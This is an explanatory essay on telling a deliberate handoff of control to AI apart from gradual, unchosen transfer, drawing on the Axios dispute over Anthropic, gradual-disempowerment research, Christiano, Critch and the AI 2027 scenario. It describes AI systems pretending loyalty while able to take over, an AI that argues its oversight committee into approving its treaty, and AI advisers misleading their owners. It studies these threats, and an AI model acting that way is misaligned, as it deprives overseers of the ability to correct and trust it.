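# Telling a deliberate handoff to AI apart from a transfer no one chose

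## What it means to hand control to AI

A handoff (or handover) to artificial intelligence is the passing of control over important decisions from people to AI systems. The term covers small cases, such as a programmer letting a coding tool choose how to organize files, and very large ones, such as a government letting AI systems run its diplomacy. In a deliberate handoff, some body decides on the transfer, knows what it is giving up, and could refuse. In a de facto transfer, control passes in practice although no one decided that it should, for instance because competing firms and ministries each delegate a little more every year. Either can leave AI systems making the choices that steer a society, and it can be hard to tell which has taken place.

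In November 2026, the Axios news article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued in public for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

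Rivals had already criticized the idea of handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for people's "agency and control and voice in the future" is "a terrible sales pitch". Both remarks appear in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

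Amodei replied on November 25 that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). His view was "mixed" on letting an AI system carry out a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from end to end. He wrote that more autonomy for AI on such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases", though some deployments may need to slow down or stop (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Altman, supposedly on the opposite side, had also told a conference that a gradual handover of society's future to AI was a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

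Much of the trouble is that "handover" can mean quite different things, as the past remarks Mills collected from Amodei show. Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first, and that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to the humans on them. In a 2024 essay, he also imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Safety, weapons and research are particular fields, but deciding who gets what across an economy comes close to governing. Amodei offered that economy as one possible future and added that the distribution could derive from human values.

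Commentators have read this record in opposite ways. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the Axios framing uncharitable at best, because people already give AI some decision-making power whenever they leave a coding tool to work, and finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that support for handover is a fair inference from Amodei's writing and from plainer statements by other leaders at Anthropic. But Williams uses "handover" to mean giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the direction of the species, which someone could oppose while still delegating a great deal of programming to AI.

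Research groups and essayists define the handover differently. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, defines AI handoff as the process by which humans hand over significant decision-making power. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* defines deferring to AI systems as letting them do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage other risks and make the strategic decisions. A single company could defer to AI in most of these ways while every government kept its powers. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) is about all of civilization. In it, humanity cedes control of its future to a godlike AI and lives on in comfort, with no say in where it is heading. Teslo found concrete accounts of this hard to find. An essay by the blogger Scott Alexander describes several versions. In the one titled "God",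 people first satisfy themselves that an AI is fully aligned, meaning that its aims fit theirs, and then let it choose a direction for itself and for them.

### Control and authority

Explaining what passes from people to AI in any of these cases requires a definition of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the literature on losing control seldom gives one. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone desires. The goals must be plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't count as controlling it. Control therefore depends on what people can get done, whatever else they command. In one of their examples, a farmer who has a fine harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

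A person or group must meet four conditions to be in control in this sense. They must be able to set goals and change them. They must have a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. They need enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which is called requisite variety in cybernetics. And the parts they work through must have goals that are compatible enough with their own.

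People can delegate these functions separately. A parliament that takes all its figures from an AI system has delegated the sensing. If the system also drafts the bills, the parliament has delegated most of the deciding, and if the system runs the agencies, the parliament has delegated the intervening too. The members may still set goals throughout, but by this definition their control depends on whether they could drop one of those goals against the system's advice and make the change last.

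Chin and colleagues also distinguish the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to reach them, which helps clarify Amodei's line between governing and doing a task. A car that drives to the address its passenger typed in is part of the system the passenger uses, whereas an AI that decided where a city's people should live would be setting the goals. The distinction is not sharp, because goals come in hierarchies. An AI that writes an entire program to meet someone else's goal makes hundreds of lower-level decisions, and some of them, such as what data to keep about users, may matter more to the people affected than the goal does.

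Amodei's line is hardest to apply to building new AI models, because whoever shapes the next model helps set the aims of every system that descends from it, even though the work looks like a task. Amodei allowed that "we may want limits" here, as The Straits Times reports, and said that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He did not say where the limit should fall.

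On this account, control is a matter of degree, and it is relative to who holds it and at what level. A minister can lose control of a department's daily business but keep control of its policy. An AI company's executives can control a transfer that no one else controls. Chin and colleagues point out that enough disruption can also make people lose control without AI gaining it. A handoff is narrower than a loss of control because it requires a recipient.

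The control an AI system receives may have no legal form. Formal authority is the recognized right to decide, whether or not its holder uses it. Effective control, which the definition above describes, is the practical ability to set goals and achieve them. A person or system can have one without the other. A constitutional monarch who signs every bill has formal authority over legislation but almost no effective control. An AI system could be in the opposite position, with no legal power to decide anything but a staff of officials who adopt whatever it proposes. If a firm gave an AI system a seat on its board but the engineers who write its instructions determined how it voted, the firm would have handed over formal authority without effective control.

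According to Castro, Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". A rule like that would establish who has formal authority over AI, but not whether those people could still exercise that authority. The same is true of what Amodei's rivals have said about human control.

### Trust handoff and decision handoff

In March 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished two kinds of handoff, and *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* restates the distinction. In a trust handoff, people put AI systems in a position to seize control and rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, people let AI systems make the decisions, either openly or through a human who approves whatever the systems recommend.

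Kokotajlo gives a small example of a trust handoff from his own programming. Claude had written most of his code, and Anthropic's security tests indicated that it could have planted weaknesses there without his noticing. He thought it probably would not. His large example is from *AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote with colleagues. By September 2027, thousands of copies of a model named Agent-4 are running in a fictional company's data centers. They outdo every human at coding and hacking, have helped set up the security of their own network, and now have the job of designing their successor. If Agent-4 is not as loyal as it seems, the company has no way to stop it, and quite possibly no one else does either.

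The decision handoffs are similar at both scales. On the small scale, Kokotajlo stopped choosing how his program should work inside. He gave Claude the general aim and accepted each suggestion unless two seconds' reading showed it to be absurd. On the large scale, in the same scenario, an American AI system instructed to obey a human Oversight Committee negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart in July 2028. The committee raises no objection. Whenever its members objected in the past, the system patiently explained why they were wrong until they agreed and approved. The committee still has formal authority over foreign policy, but the system has effective control.

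A trust handoff and a decision handoff can each occur without the other. AI systems might only advise the people who make every important decision, yet be able to break out of their data centers and take over if they tried. That would be a trust handoff without a decision handoff. A promise always to keep a "human in the loop" therefore rules out the open form of decision handoff but not a trust handoff. A city that lets a program choose the routes of all its food inspectors has made a decision handoff without a trust handoff, because the program makes the decisions but can't stop a clerk from switching it off.

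It is harder to make a large decision handoff without also making a trust handoff. An AI that decides on treatment for a hospital's patients could also kill them, and one that directs a country's military strategy could do far more harm. Kokotajlo suggests that people may accept a trust handoff because they want AI to make the decisions and see no way to get that without making themselves vulnerable to it.

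Even if an AI is trustworthy, handing decisions over to it may be a mistake. Kokotajlo compares this to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. The board could be right to reject a candidate who would never lie to it and would leave when told to, if that person's different values or greater taste for risk would take the organization in a direction the board does not want.

The weak point in the idea of a trust handoff is the word "could". The employees of any large company could wreck it if they all acted together, but few would say the shareholders had handed over control. Laws, wages and mutual suspicion make such joint action unlikely. Whether a population of AI systems "could" take over likewise depends on how well the copies would coordinate and who would be there to stop them, so two informed observers may disagree about whether a trust handoff has happened yet. A company can also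 make a trust handoff through a routine upgrade, without choosing to. If it replaces a model with a more capable one and leaves the permissions unchanged, the new model may be able to take over when the old one could not.

### Given, seized or adrift

People can give control to AI systems, or AI systems can seize it against the will of those who held it. Control can also drift to AI systems as many small delegations add up and people gradually lose influence, which is the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment. Most definitions of handover assume that people give control away. Apollo Research speaks of humans handing over power, and Teslo of humanity ceding it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something closer to drift, a world in which people no longer understand the finance, politics or science they depend on. That could happen without any government giving up any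 of its powers.

The same end state can result from a deliberate handoff or from a transfer no one chose, so telling them apart requires looking at the history. Chin and colleagues summarize three kinds of human disempowerment distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems may actively exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or play the key role in determining humanity's future. The last of these, which Bales calls disenfranchisement, could follow a referendum, a coup or forty years of people relying on AI because it was convenient. A seizure by AI is unchosen by definition, so the difficult task is distinguishing control that people chose to give from control that shifted to AI gradually without a choice. Seizure is relevant to that task only because a trust handoff, chosen or not, is what makes seizure possible.

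Four marks distinguish a transfer that people chose:

1. There is a decision point, a moment at which someone puts the question of handing over, can answer no, and answers before the transfer takes effect.
2. An authorizing body, meaning a person, group or institution with the right to decide, gives the answer.
3. That body has a real alternative to handing over, one that is available, that it knows about, and that it could bear.
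4. It is free of race pressure, the pressure to hand over because rivals will gain or do harm if it does not.

All of them are matters of degree. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that each new Claude model directly accelerates the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. People at the company presumably approved each extension of Claude's work. Together, those approvals are more of a decision than no approval would be, but less of one than a single vote on whether Claude should do nearly all the programming.

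The right to decide also has limits. A company's directors can clearly hand over the company's own research to AI, but it is much less clear that they may hand over the prospects of people outside it. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no alternative once superintelligence arrives. If he is right, there will be nothing to choose, but if he is wrong and most of his colleagues agree with him, no one will take the alternative that exists. There are also intermediate cases, in which people know about an alternative but could take it only with great sacrifice.

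Race pressure varies just as widely. Firms and states face some competition in almost everything they do, so almost no decision would count as deliberate if it had to be completely free of competition. Amodei's remark about autonomous weapons describes the strong form, in which an adversary deploys them first and whoever abstains may be defeated.

A transfer with all four marks would be deliberate, but it might still be illegitimate or unwise. A majority could vote, freely and knowingly, to give AI systems powers that it had no right to take from a minority or from later generations. A legislature could choose carefully and still pick a system that governs badly. Drift can also turn out well. A hospital might gradually come to rely on a diagnostic program that no one formally adopted, and fewer patients might die as a result, but its doctors would still not have chosen the arrangement.

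## How control passes when no one decides

In the 1950s, a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, but they were the only reliable way to reach the city in all weather. Many people drove, flew or took a bus whenever they could, so the line earned too little to continue. The railway closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters. Cornell economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 paper, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes.

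The travelers chose only how to make each day's trip, and no one asked them whether Ithaca should have a train. Someone who drove in good weather took a fare away from the train they would want in the next snowstorm. Kahn observed that when the separate choices of a hundred consumers lead the market to make one large change, the same hundred people might have voted against it. In his words, the consumer "can be victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which he chooses.

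Each of those trips was voluntary and probably sensible, but people can make every choice freely without choosing the combined result. No single traveler could have saved the line by buying another ticket, so it would be odd to infer from the travelers' behavior that they wanted it closed.

The railway, though, did decide. It had to make one large, long-term choice about the line and was entitled to make it, but the passengers had no part in it. A transfer of control to AI can happen the same way. If a bank's directors replace all their loan officers with an AI system, the directors have made that decision without the borrowers. In a clearer case of a transfer no one chose, no board or ministry ever adds up the delegations and approves or rejects the total. According to Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*, only a government can put the big decision to voters, and special interests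 or a lack of foresight often keep it from doing so.

### Accumulated delegation

Kahn's problem can also arise inside a single office, without a market. Accumulated delegation happens when people hand decisions to AI in many small steps, each reasonable on its own, that together transfer control.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ministry makes 200 kinds of decision, from issuing permits to allocating grants. Each year its officials hand an AI system 15% of the kinds that people still make, starting with those it handles best. They hand over 30 kinds in the first year, about 26 in the second, and about 7 in the tenth. After *n* years people still make 200 × 0.85ⁿ kinds of decision, or about 89 after five years and 39 after ten.

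No step is larger than the first. If the ministry had a rule that the minister must review any delegation bigger than last year's, the rule would never apply. The AI system comes to make more than half of the kinds of decision during the fifth year, when the officials hand over about 16 kinds, roughly half as many as in the first year, so they would have no particular reason to stop and discuss it. The arithmetic doesn't show whether the officials would have agreed at the outset to give up 161 of the ministry's 200 kinds of decision, and in this story no one ever asked them.

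Counting kinds of decision is a crude way to measure control, since it gives a parking permit the same weight as a budget. If the 39 kinds left to the officials include setting the ministry's aims, appointing its staff and rewriting the AI system's instructions, the officials could still be in control as Chin and colleagues define it. They could also lose control much earlier, while they still made 150 kinds of decision, if all their figures came from the AI system.

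*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that reasonable delegations become dangerous when their combined effect weakens the institutions through which people challenge decisions, revise objectives or change how they use AI. This is a better test than counting the delegations. The disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. A ministry that had delegated 161 kinds of decision but could take them all back within a month would not be permanently disempowered.

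### Why the delegation might not stop

The ministry's 15% a year was an assumption. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons why real institutions might keep delegating, and why people might lose influence as that happens.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people far better than they might, though imperfectly. Part of the answer is that people make them do so by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The rest is that these systems have depended on people to function. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate control, and that people overlook it because no one has ever seen a society without it.

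If AI can do people's work, the need for people shrinks, and the ways they deliberately exert control weaken too. A strike doesn't threaten an employer who can run the plant without the strikers. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may also pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

People earn money mainly by working and spend it on what they want, which gives firms a reason to produce what people want. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures that put consumer spending at around 70% of American GDP and labor's share at around 60% for over a century. If AI replaced most labor, households would lose most of their wage income, and serving them would become a smaller part of business. Firms that kept strict human oversight would be slower than firms that did not. People who expected AI to take over an occupation would stop training for it, which would leave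 employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

Economic output could grow the whole time. In the milder version of this outcome, people stay rich through investments or state payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the severe version, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is wealthy.

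The argument about culture is that AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep a harmful idea going even if it ruined the people who held it. Beliefs and practices have always spread through people, so those that ruined their holders tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is suggestive but not very strong, because Sydney first spread through people who found it fascinating.

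Human culture might flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

States have needed people to pay taxes, which gives them a reason to want an educated and productive population. They have also needed people to serve as police officers and soldiers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. An AI security force might not refuse, and it might detect unrest early enough to prevent it. Legislators might ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to word them, and what the existing law is. Elections would continue as before, but their results would matter less.

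The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, which live off oil or similar revenues and therefore need their citizens less. Political scientists have long observed that such governments tend to be less answerable to the public. But there are exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that laws and habits can last long after a government's need for its citizens has weakened. Kulveit and colleagues write that the fit between institutions and human interests "has been stable only because of the necessity of human participation", but the evidence from rentier states is not strong enough to justify "only".

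Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy state to fix the economy, or a healthy culture to fix the state, often moves the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen an income, the citizens are no longer poor, but they become dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government instead restricts what AI systems may publish, its officials gain power over how citizens understand the world. If a reform gives voters more direct power over the government, whoever can sway the voters gains that power too. Meanwhile, the companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising to protect the change.

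None of this requires a plan by people or AI systems. Firms, officials and individuals only need to follow the incentives in front of them. Many people would still be making decisions, and Kulveit and colleagues foresee explicit policies that remove humans from certain government processes. A tax office, a hospital system and an air force could each make a deliberate handoff, with a recorded vote, and the combined result could still be a de facto transfer of control over society that no one had voted on.

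### Earlier accounts of the same drift

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a version of this worry in *What failure looks like* (2019), before it had its current name. His main addition is an account of why people might not notice the transfer. He starts from the fact that machine learning works best on goals that can be measured over a short time. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes, and easier to raise people's stated satisfaction than to help them live well. Institutions adopt these measures as stand-ins for what they want, and AI systems get steadily better at improving the measured results.

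For a while, people notice when a measure no longer serves its purpose, and they correct it. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for them, and they automate those as well. By then, a police department might be hiding its failures and suppressing complaints to keep the public feeling safe. Investors would still own their companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but the advisers around them would mislead them into thinking they had succeeded.

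Ithaca's commuters saw the trains stop, but in Christiano's story there "may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Some would sense a problem and push for reform without knowing what to reform. Educated people could reasonably doubt that anything was wrong, since most of them would be getting richer and the new influences on government would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

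Sahoo (2026) makes a similar point about public institutions in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Sahoo argues that the loss of control would be invisible because officials could defend each delegation as a rational response to technical constraints. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to govern declines past recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if there are safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. Those numbers depend on the equations Sahoo chose, so they are not a forecast for any real government.

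In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch explains why one person's refusal might not matter. In his story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies and can replace nearly all its workers. The human board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving people or only keeping them content.

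Critch then retells the story with changes, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, engineers automate their work before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax theirs or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments can't do that without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

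He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course whoever carries out the individual steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, and it may be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it. Finding the executive who signed an approval is therefore not enough to establish whether a transfer was chosen, because someone else might have signed it a month later.

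Three stories by the same writer can show that such a process is conceivable, but they can hardly show that it is robust. It is also unclear why harm would follow if the AI systems are loyal. A fully automated company could trade as fast as its rivals and still do exactly what its shareholders wanted with the proceeds. Critch explains the harm by supposing that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training that no longer match anyone's interests. Kulveit and colleagues don't need that assumption. In their account, the public can lose influence over the economy or the state even if each AI system does just what its owner asked, because no owner asked it to preserve that influence.

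Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced the idea of a threshold in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken a society to the point where a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Her scenario, set in 2040, combines AI-made propaganda, attacks on household devices and power grids, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. She compares the process to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up.

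Her scenario ends in collapse, with no AI system in control, so it is not a handoff. But the idea of a threshold also applies to delegation, because a small step can have a large effect if a system is already close to its limit. The seven kinds of decision the ministry gave up in its tenth year might matter more than the thirty it gave up in its first, for example if one of the seven was auditing the AI system's work.

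### Delegation in 2026

Delegation to AI has gone furthest in writing software, above all at the companies that build AI. Before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company added to its products. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to AI Brief's *Claude now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code* (2026), and by September the company put the figure above 90%. Anthropic's paper "When AI builds itself" is the source of the May figure and also proposes a way for the world to pause the development of the most advanced AI and verify the pause, according to VibecodedThis's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes Over 80% of Its Own Production Code*.

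Some engineers had stopped writing code altogether by the start of the year. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said he had submitted 22 sets of changes one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude, and an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" said he no longer wrote any code himself (Fortune, 2026). Delegation also extends beyond software. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said on a podcast that Claude produces financial statements and can generate the company's monthly financial review, according to TechSpot.

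Elsewhere the shares are lower. DX, a company that tracks how software organizations use AI, asks developers how much of their finished code they believe AI wrote. Its newsletter *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* covers more than 500 organizations in the first quarter of 2026. The average rose from 22% the previous quarter to 27.4%, according to a passage from the newsletter quoted on the website Lenz. Amplifying (2026) looked for direct traces of AI and found Claude Code's mark on 16.9% of 1,990 recent proposals to change publicly visible software. That figure is a minimum, because a common way of merging changes removes the mark.

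These percentages describe who writes the code, which is different from who controls it. For decades, programs called compilers have produced nearly all of the instructions that computers run, and no one thinks that compilers control the software industry. Anthropic's engineers could keep full control while Claude writes 90% of the code if they decide what each program should do, understand what Claude gives them and could go back to writing it themselves. Engineers who accept whatever Claude proposes could have very little control even at 30%. Cherny's 27 sets of changes come to one every 18 minutes over an eight-hour day, which limits how closely he can have studied each one, though some may have been tiny. Anthropic itself also cautioned that lines of code exaggerate how much useful work AI has done.

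Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would address the question more directly than the coding figures, which cover none of them. The measures include the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, since people can't easily direct a legal system they can't follow.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what people delegate in private life. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs about reality, adopt moral judgments that weren't their own, or act against their own values. The severe form of each appeared in fewer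 than one conversation in a thousand, but was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked 50 to 100 times or more in a single conversation for the exact words to send to a romantic interest. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

The moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations with user feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and a change in who gives feedback could explain it. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. That fits Kahn's point, because someone can be pleased with every exchange and still dislike their combined effect.

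The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since the researchers could seldom see what people did afterwards. It also concerned individuals, and people could still firmly control the government of a country where many citizens let AI write their love letters. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between individual and collective control, though their data do not test this hypothesis. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the people in those teams no longer act on their own values, more and more important work would reflect values that no one on the team holds.

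### Whether people would resist

The accounts of drift all depend on people either going along with it or failing when they resist. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes this assumption in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), arguing that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, lost jobs lead to lost political influence, which leads to more lost jobs, and nothing interrupts the cycle. Jedlička finds it hard to reconcile the history of technology with a public that looks on while society heads toward disaster.

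Jedlička describes several ways in which the slide could slow, split or reverse. People respond to what they believe AI means for them, whatever its actual effects, just as depositors who believe a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. They also organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters bargained and went on strike over the use of AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data. Jedlička adds that many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the textile workers were.

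Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI is taking away their freedom and fight to get it back. He imagines these groups becoming opposed political blocs.

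He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity". In a technological singularity, AI reaches a threshold beyond which it transforms everything. A social singularity would occur if people expected that threshold and reacted strongly enough to change how companies and governments develop AI. It could happen before the technology arrives, and might prevent it from arriving.

The charge that these accounts leave out resistance is only partly fair. Christiano expects populist movements for reform and expects some states to "put on the brakes", and Critch includes both regulation and an attempted shutdown. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and devote a chapter to what might help. But all of them assume that the resistance fails, and give it far less attention than they give the pressures to delegate.

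The ministry example shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose that scandals, strikes and court rulings make the ministry take back 5% of the AI system's kinds of decision each year, while it continues to hand over 15% of those people still make. After ten years people make about 66 kinds of decision instead of 39, and the number eventually settles at 50. To keep people making half of the 200, the ministry would have to take decisions back at the same rate as it handed them over. Moderate resistance would therefore stop the transfer before it was complete, but only after the AI system had taken over most of the decisions. The outcome then depends on whether resistance grows or fades, and neither side of the argument has a way to estimate that.

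Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think public resistance would fade. People have the most leverage early on, while governments still need their taxes and military service, but that is also when people have the least to complain about. By the time the losses are plain, an AI-run security force might be able to stop any uprising. Jedlička's best answer is that people can become alarmed in advance. If fear of what AI will become is enough to move them, they may act while they still have leverage.

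The machine-breakers show that people resist technologies that threaten their living, but Jedlička grants that the direct impact of those revolts was often short-lived, and the mechanization of weaving and threshing went ahead. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before sudden unrest interrupted them. His critique therefore seriously weakens the forecast of a smooth, worldwide and irreversible decline, but does much less to weaken the claim that control can pass to AI without anyone deciding that it should. An extended period is long enough for a great deal of delegation to accumulate, as it did at the ministry in only ten years.

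Resistance would also change the kind of transfer. When workers strike over AI or a parliament debates a ban, someone has raised a question about AI to which others can say no. The more conflict there is, the less often control will pass without anyone deciding. But the question people fight over may be much smaller than the transfer under way. Screenwriters can win rules on the use of AI in scripts without anyone asking who should compile the government's statistics. And if a government put down a revolt against AI and carried on as before, it would have made a decision, over the objections of the people who had revolted.

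## What counts as a decision point

A vote, a signature or a board minute counts as the decision point for a handoff only if it passes four tests: the people deciding were asked about the transfer itself, they could say no, they answered before the transfer took effect, and they knew roughly how much they were giving up.

Suppose a hospital's doctors have begun to follow a diagnostic program, and in March the board votes to renew its license after reviewing the price and the security report. No one has asked the board who should diagnose patients. If the board did discuss diagnosis but could only choose between two companies' programs, it could not have refused to hand it over. If it could have refused but didn't vote until June, and the program had taken over in January, the vote came too late. And if it voted in time but was told the program was a "second opinion", when doctors in the trial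 had overruled it only twice in a thousand cases, the board handed over diagnosis while believing the program would only give advice.

The last test includes the word "roughly" because no one who delegates can foresee every decision that will follow. The board would need to know which decisions the program will make, how often doctors are likely to overrule it, and whether the hospital could go back. Outsiders mostly lack this kind of information about AI companies. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research wants governments to get reports on how much of the work in the relevant loops the companies have automated. A legislature with such reports could know what it was voting on, though the reports would not themselves create a decision point.

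The most common problem may be that no one asks whether to hand control to AI. The AI company employee who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to rule by AI sounded to her as if someone else had already settled the matter. If the engineers think the executives have settled it, and the executives think it was settled by technology or their rivals, then everyone is carrying out a decision that no one made. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want a handover, but have no better plan and hope that one will turn up. If so, a leader's statement that handover is not the plan doesn't count as a refusal either, because it would do nothing to stop the transfer.

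The timing test is hard to apply because a trust handoff and a decision handoff can happen at different times. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo describes the decision handoff as the more intense form and expects it to come somewhat later, possibly much later. In the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI systems take over the world, the point of no return comes around September 2027, while the systems are still pretending to be loyal. A vote the next summer on whether to let them run diplomacy could look like a valid decision point, with a clear question and the option to vote no, but the systems could already ignore the result.

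### Drawing a line on a spectrum

The four tests require a moment to examine, and a reader who replied to Kokotajlo's post doubted there would be one. The reader argued that handoff is a spectrum, and that it is unhelpful to reduce it to a yes or no and treat it as an event with a date. The reader also thought it unlikely that anyone would ever make a decision that felt clearly like handing over trust. If no one says where the line is, no one can show that a forecast of a handoff by a certain year was wrong, and two people who argue about whether handoff is inevitable may be picturing the same future.

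Kokotajlo agreed that it would be nice if the concepts were easier to measure. They are hard to measure partly because the size of a handoff depends on several things: how much damage the AI systems could do, how closely people still check their work, how many people or institutions have handed over decisions, and which decisions those are. A company's handoff could be large in one of these respects and small in another.

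The boundary is vague, but people often deal with vague boundaries by choosing a line. Most countries let people vote from the day they turn eighteen, for example, although people mature gradually. Lawmakers could reasonably have chosen seventeen or twenty, though not five. The exact age is somewhat arbitrary, but once lawmakers set it, everyone can tell whether a person has reached it.

A legislature could do the same with delegation. In the ministry that hands an AI system 15% of its remaining kinds of decision each year, no natural boundary separates the hundredth kind from the hundred and first. But a law could bar the system from making more than half of the ministry's 200 kinds of decision without a vote. The officials would reach that limit in the fifth year, after handing over four of the about 16 kinds they had planned for that year, and would have to stop and ask for a vote. They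 might still get around the rule by counting thirty kinds of permit as one, so someone outside the ministry would have to do the counting.

The line can also depend on subject matter. The kind of deference Redwood Research has in mind would let AI systems manage the risks of powerful AI while people keep control of longer-run decisions that depend on values, such as how Earth should be governed. That boundary is vague too. An AI system told to prevent engineered pandemics might try to monitor every biology laboratory in the world, which would be both risk management and governance. Someone would have to rule on such cases, and each ruling could itself be a small decision point.

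This reply to the objection shows only that people can create a decision point where there was none, not that they will. The reader may well be right that no one will ever feel they are handing over control, but a decision doesn't require that feeling. An official who signs a clearly explained order on a busy afternoon has made a decision, whatever it felt like. If no one sets a point for deciding and no one asks whether to hand over control, the transfer is de facto, however gradual it was, and the tests classify it correctly.

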